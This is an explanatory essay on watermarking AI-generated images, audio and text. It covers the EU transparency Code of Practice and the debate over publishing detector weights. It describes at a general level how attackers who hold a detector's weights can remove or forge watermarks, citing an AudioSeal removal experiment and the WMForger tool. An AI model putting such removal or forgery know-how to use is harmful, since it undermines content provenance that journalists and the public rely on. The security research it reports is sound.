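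Stable Signature was designed for this case. It puts the mark in the generator's decoder, and many people who customise a generator retrain only the part that composes the image, which leaves the decoder and its signature unchanged. But the decoder is a separate component, so a user who has a compatible unmarked one can swap it in.

DistSeal, which Meta's researchers published in 2026, offers a way around this. The researchers first train a watermarker that works on the compressed image rather than on pixels, then train either the decoder or the generator to imitate its marked output. If the mark is in the generator, swapping the decoder no longer removes it. But customising the generator later changes the weights that produce the mark, so the mark may fade even if nobody intends to remove it.

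Later fine-tuning can weaken or remove a watermark built into an open model. When Fernandez and colleagues retrained a Stable Signature decoder to remove the signature, image quality visibly worsened as the mark weakened. A year later, *Stable Signature is Unstable* (Hu and colleagues, 2024) reported removing the signature while preserving image quality. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen and colleagues, 2025) tested watermarks built into the open weights of text generators and found that existing methods did not reliably survive common changes such as fine-tuning or merging two models. Although those tests did not cover image generators, they suggest that ordinary customisation can be a problem as well as deliberate removal.

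The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) required signatories that release open-weight models to encode a mark in the weights during training. Its glossary, however, describes the security of such a mark as "inherently limited", because the key has to come with the model, at least implicitly. Anyone with the weights can also produce as many marked images as they like and study them.

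The second draft, in March 2026, dropped the separate measure for open weights. Bontcheva and colleagues explained that elements of the first draft that went beyond the AI Act were now voluntary. A compulsory mark in the weights would go beyond the Act, since Article 50(2) covers systems and not models. The final text only encourages model providers to build in a watermark, mainly to help the companies that use their models. Signatories must normally forbid users from removing metadata marks, but for open-source releases a note in the documentation is enough.

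This gives up some protection, because many people never change a default setting, and a mark in the weights would identify their images even if a determined user could remove it. A company can currently sign the Code and publish weights without a watermark, provided that any complete systems it supplies mark their output.

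## Should watermark detectors be public?

The EU's Code leaves companies to choose whether to publish their detectors. Meta has done so for its research models but not for Content Seal. People tend to describe this as a choice between open source and closed, but "open source" can refer to four different things:

- The method. Meta has published papers explaining how Stable Signature, AudioSeal, Watermark Anything and Video Seal work.
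- The training code, which lets other people produce an embedder and a detector of their own. Meta released this for Video Seal, as The Decoder reported.
- The weights of a research model, which let anybody run that particular embedder and detector. Meta offers these for the Meta Seal family, which Meta describes as "official research implementations".
- The weights of the detector that a company relies on in production. Meta has not released Content Seal's. The news site AInauten objects that a mark only Meta can verify is of little use to newsrooms.

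Most of the disagreement is about production detectors, but a research detector can easily become one. If a small company watermarks its videos with the published copy of Video Seal, any attacker can download the detector the company depends on.

### The case for openness

Fernandez argued for openness when Meta released Video Seal in December 2024. In a TechCrunch interview that also appears in Creative Collaboration's *Meta debuts a tool for watermarking AI-generated videos* (2024), he complained that some existing tools "weren't open or reproducible". At the same time, Meta launched Omni Seal Bench, a public leaderboard that compares watermarking methods across several kinds of media. Meta's own models compete on it, but outsiders can download them and repeat the tests, which they can't do with a closed watermark such as Content Seal.

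Researchers outside Meta have also examined its models. In *Limitations of watermarking AI-generated speech using AudioSeal*, Faziludeen, Sankar and colleagues (2025) studied how well AudioSeal's marks hold up, and called AudioSeal the most advanced algorithm proposed for marking AI speech.

The reply is that tests of a research model don't tell us much about a product that may not use that model, and that testers can often work without the weights. Reuters used only Meta's website to find that the Content Seal detector missed many cropped images.

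False alarms are much harder to test that way. Suppose a company claims that its detector wrongly flags fewer than one image in a million. To be 95% confident of this, a tester would have to check about three million unmarked images and get no false alarms (at a true rate of one in a million, the chance of getting none is about e⁻³, or 5%). On a website that allowed 1,000 checks a day, this would take over eight years. A tester who had the weights and a computer that processed 100 images a second would finish in just over eight hours. However, a company could give the weights to an auditor in confidence instead of publishing them.

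Meta gave broader reasons for releasing Video Seal. In a statement quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Meta Releases New Tool for Watermarking AI-Generated Videos* (2024), it cited the need for safeguards against imitation and manipulation. On Meta's research site, Fernandez and Elsahar say they released the code, models and demo to encourage further research and development. Fernandez also told TechCrunch that he hoped more developers would "integrate some form of watermarking into their work". The release matters most to small companies, which may not have the staff to design their own watermark. TechCrunch doubted that developers had much reason to adopt Video Seal, especially if they already had a proprietary system. The EU's marking duty has since given them a reason, but a small company that uses the published weights also takes on their security problems.

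Public detectors would also help platforms recognise content from each other's generators. Srinivasan (2024), in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, notes that a developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so companies have to coordinate. In his thesis, Fernandez gives the example of Suno, a music generator that watermarks its songs. No platform checked for the mark when he wrote in January 2025. If Suno published its detector, Spotify could run it on every upload without negotiating a contract. But Suno could also give Spotify a private copy, so this argument supports sharing detectors but not necessarily publishing them.

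Fernandez argues that if only the company behind a generator can check for its watermark, the company is "both judge and jury". If a damaging fake of a politician might have come from Meta's generator, for example, Meta would have an interest in the answer, and nobody else could check it. Fernandez would rather have trusted, unbiased bodies handle watermarking and detection, though he does not say who they should be or who would govern them. A public detector would avoid those questions and free journalists from the daily limits on a company's website. But an independent body could provide much of the same benefit with a confidential copy of the detector.

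### What an attacker gains from the weights

A watermark can be robust without being secure. Fernandez takes this distinction from a 2005 paper by Cayre and colleagues in his June 2026 talk. Security, unlike robustness, is about whether unauthorised people can remove, read or write the hidden message. He says a detector is "extremely easy to attack" if the attacker has white-box access, meaning access to its weights. With black-box access, he says, an attack is hard "but not impossible".

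An attacker who has the weights can calculate how small changes to a file affect the detector's output, instead of guessing. This helps them remove a mark from a fake or add one to a genuine recording.

San Roman and colleagues, including Fernandez, tested how much an attacker's level of access helps in removing watermarks made by AudioSeal, which marks speech. They watermarked 1,000 five-second clips and tried to remove the marks with three levels of access. With the detector's weights, they increased the detection error by around 80% while the speech still scored above 4 on PESQ, a standard measure of speech quality. They regard speech that scores below 4 as strongly degraded.

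They then simulated an attacker who lacked the weights but could train a similar system from the same code and data. In the last test, the attacker knew nothing about the method and had only samples of marked and unmarked speech. Both attacks worked better than adding random noise, but increasing the error by 50% required a significant loss of sound quality.

San Roman and colleagues concluded that a company can publish its training code and tell people that its audio carries a watermark, but should keep the detector's weights confidential. Meta published AudioSeal's weights, which is consistent with this advice as long as people use the published model for research and train a private model for products. If a company uses the published model in a product, a capable attacker can remove the watermark with little audible damage.

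San Roman and colleagues tested removal but not forgery. None of their three cases limited the attacker to submitting files to the real detector and seeing its answers, which is what a public website allows. So their results support keeping the weights private, but don't show how safe a website would be.

Fernandez thinks forgery may be the more serious problem. Someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph of a massacre could add an AI company's watermark to a copy, then circulate the copy and cite the company's detector as proof that the picture was fake. He wrote in his thesis that forging a mark was very difficult without white-box access. But Meta has published WMForger, a tool that forges watermarks with only black-box access, so that researchers can test their defences.

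Fernandez also argues that people worry too much about attacks. A criminal organisation or hostile state can train its own generator and leave out the watermark, so protecting the mark from such people achieves little. He wants watermarking to discourage 99% of the population, much as Hollywood used copy protection to "keep honest people honest". Google DeepMind (2024) similarly said that its SynthID watermark wasn't built to directly stop motivated adversaries.

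If so, publishing a detector might seem to cost little, but I'm not sure the argument goes that far.

One skilled person can turn an attack into an app that lets anyone remove the watermark as easily as applying a filter. The argument also doesn't cover forgery. A state with its own generator doesn't need to remove Meta's watermark, but it may have good reason to add that watermark to someone else's genuine footage.

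### Weights as a kind of key

Security engineers usually distrust secret methods. Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. When the method is public, researchers can look for flaws in it, and a user whose key leaks can switch to a new key.

Some watermarks follow this principle, including a text watermark by Aaronson and Kirchner for which Fernandez's thesis includes proofs. A language model gives each possible next word a probability p. The program uses a secret key to generate a number R between 0 and 1 for each word, then picks the word with the highest R^(1/p). Suppose two words each have a probability of 0.5, and the key gives them R values of 0.9 and 0.4. They score 0.9² = 0.81 and 0.4² = 0.16, so the program picks the first word. Averaged over all possible keys, each word still comes up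 as often as the model intended.

The detector uses the same key to recalculate R for every word in a text, and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text averages 1 per word. Marked text averages more, because the program picks words with high R values more often (a word with R = 0.9 adds 2.3), and the difference grows with how much choice the model had. Publishing the method is fairly safe, because someone who knows the formulas still can't calculate R without the key. Publishing a working detector is unsafe because it contains the key, which anyone could then use to write marked text.

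Fernandez's image and audio detectors normally have no separate key, and their weights partly serve as one. Training starts from random numbers, so two companies that run the same code end up with different weights, and generally with different marks. But the AudioSeal experiment suggests that a similar detector gives an attacker some help, whereas a wrong guess at a good cryptographic key gives none. Weights are also harder to replace than a key, because a company whose detector leaks has to train a new one and keep the old one to read the files it has already marked.

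### Sharing a detector without publishing it

A company that follows the advice of San Roman and colleagues can take published code and train its own private weights. They trained AudioSeal on 4,500 hours of speech for 600,000 steps. Each step used 32 one-second clips, for a total of about 5,300 hours of audio, counting repeats. This should be manageable for a company that can train a voice generator. Training private weights gives small providers a tested design without giving attackers the finished detector, but nobody else can read the company's watermarks unless it shares the detector or runs a detection service.

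Google has dealt with this by persuading other companies to use its watermark. Google's *SynthID Detector* described a detector for a limited group of testers and a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA to mark AI-generated videos. By May 2026, according to InfoQ (2026), OpenAI, the South Korean company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs had joined. That July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also listed Apple as a partner.

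Google opened the detector to the public on 7 October (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon", according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). Previously, people had to use Google's Gemini assistant to check for Google's marks and OpenAI's website to check for OpenAI's.

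Platforms and the public can get much of the benefit of a common detector without anyone publishing its weights, but more people then depend on Google. The arrangement, which Massin calls "interoperable", requires using Google's technology and leaves out companies with their own watermarks, such as Meta. If the partners share weights or keys, a single leak could expose all of their marks. Fernandez raises white-box attacks in his talk for a related reason, since companies across the industry must cooperate to recognise each other's content, and a detector could leak from any company that receives a copy.

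Google's service also shows the limits of letting people submit files. Users must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and Google told Simons that it offers no alternative. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that Google bars bulk queries. Google deletes each upload after returning a result, but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. A journalist may not want to upload a confidential photograph under those conditions, and could avoid doing so with a detector that ran on their own computer.

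Such limits have a security purpose, because an attacker can use a detector to check whether an altered file still carries the mark. The more files they can submit, the more they learn. Detailed answers also help them. Google has said that its detector can highlight which parts of a picture carry the watermark, which is useful to fact-checkers but also to anyone trying to remove it. Accounts and daily limits slow down attackers and honest testers alike. Separate access for approved newsrooms and auditors would help if someone other than the watermark's owner decided who qualifies.

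### Marks that anyone could check

Content Credentials don't have this problem, because checking their signatures doesn't help anyone forge them. Ideally a watermark would work the same way.

Cryptographers call a watermark asymmetric when the company embeds it with a private key and everyone else detects it with different, public information. Fernandez cites versions for images and video from as early as 1997, and a more recent one for text. Asymmetric watermarks are harder to build than digital signatures because they have to survive compression and cropping, whereas a signature is supposed to fail when the file changes.

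Even a successful design might protect better against forgery than against removal. Fernandez writes that only the holder of the private key would be able to embed or remove such a mark. But anyone with a public detector could check altered copies on their own computer, with no account or daily limit, so the mark would have to withstand unlimited attempts to remove it.

Another approach uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A company could prove that its watermark was in a picture without revealing anything that would help people remove it. This would partly answer the "judge and jury" objection, because the company couldn't falsely claim that a picture was its own. But it could still keep quiet about a watermark unless it also had to prove when one was absent.

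Fernandez says neither approach is widely used because the methods require too much computation and are "very mathy". He wants more research on them, with the goal of a watermark that "anyone can detect, but only authorized parties can embed".

Until then, the safer course is to publish methods, training code and research models, keep production weights private, and let an independent body test and run the production detectors. The public would still have to rely on detectors run by someone else. In the June 2026 talk, Fernandez lists an online service and an open-source detector as two ways to give people detection results. He asks how best to protect the first and whether the second is "even possible".
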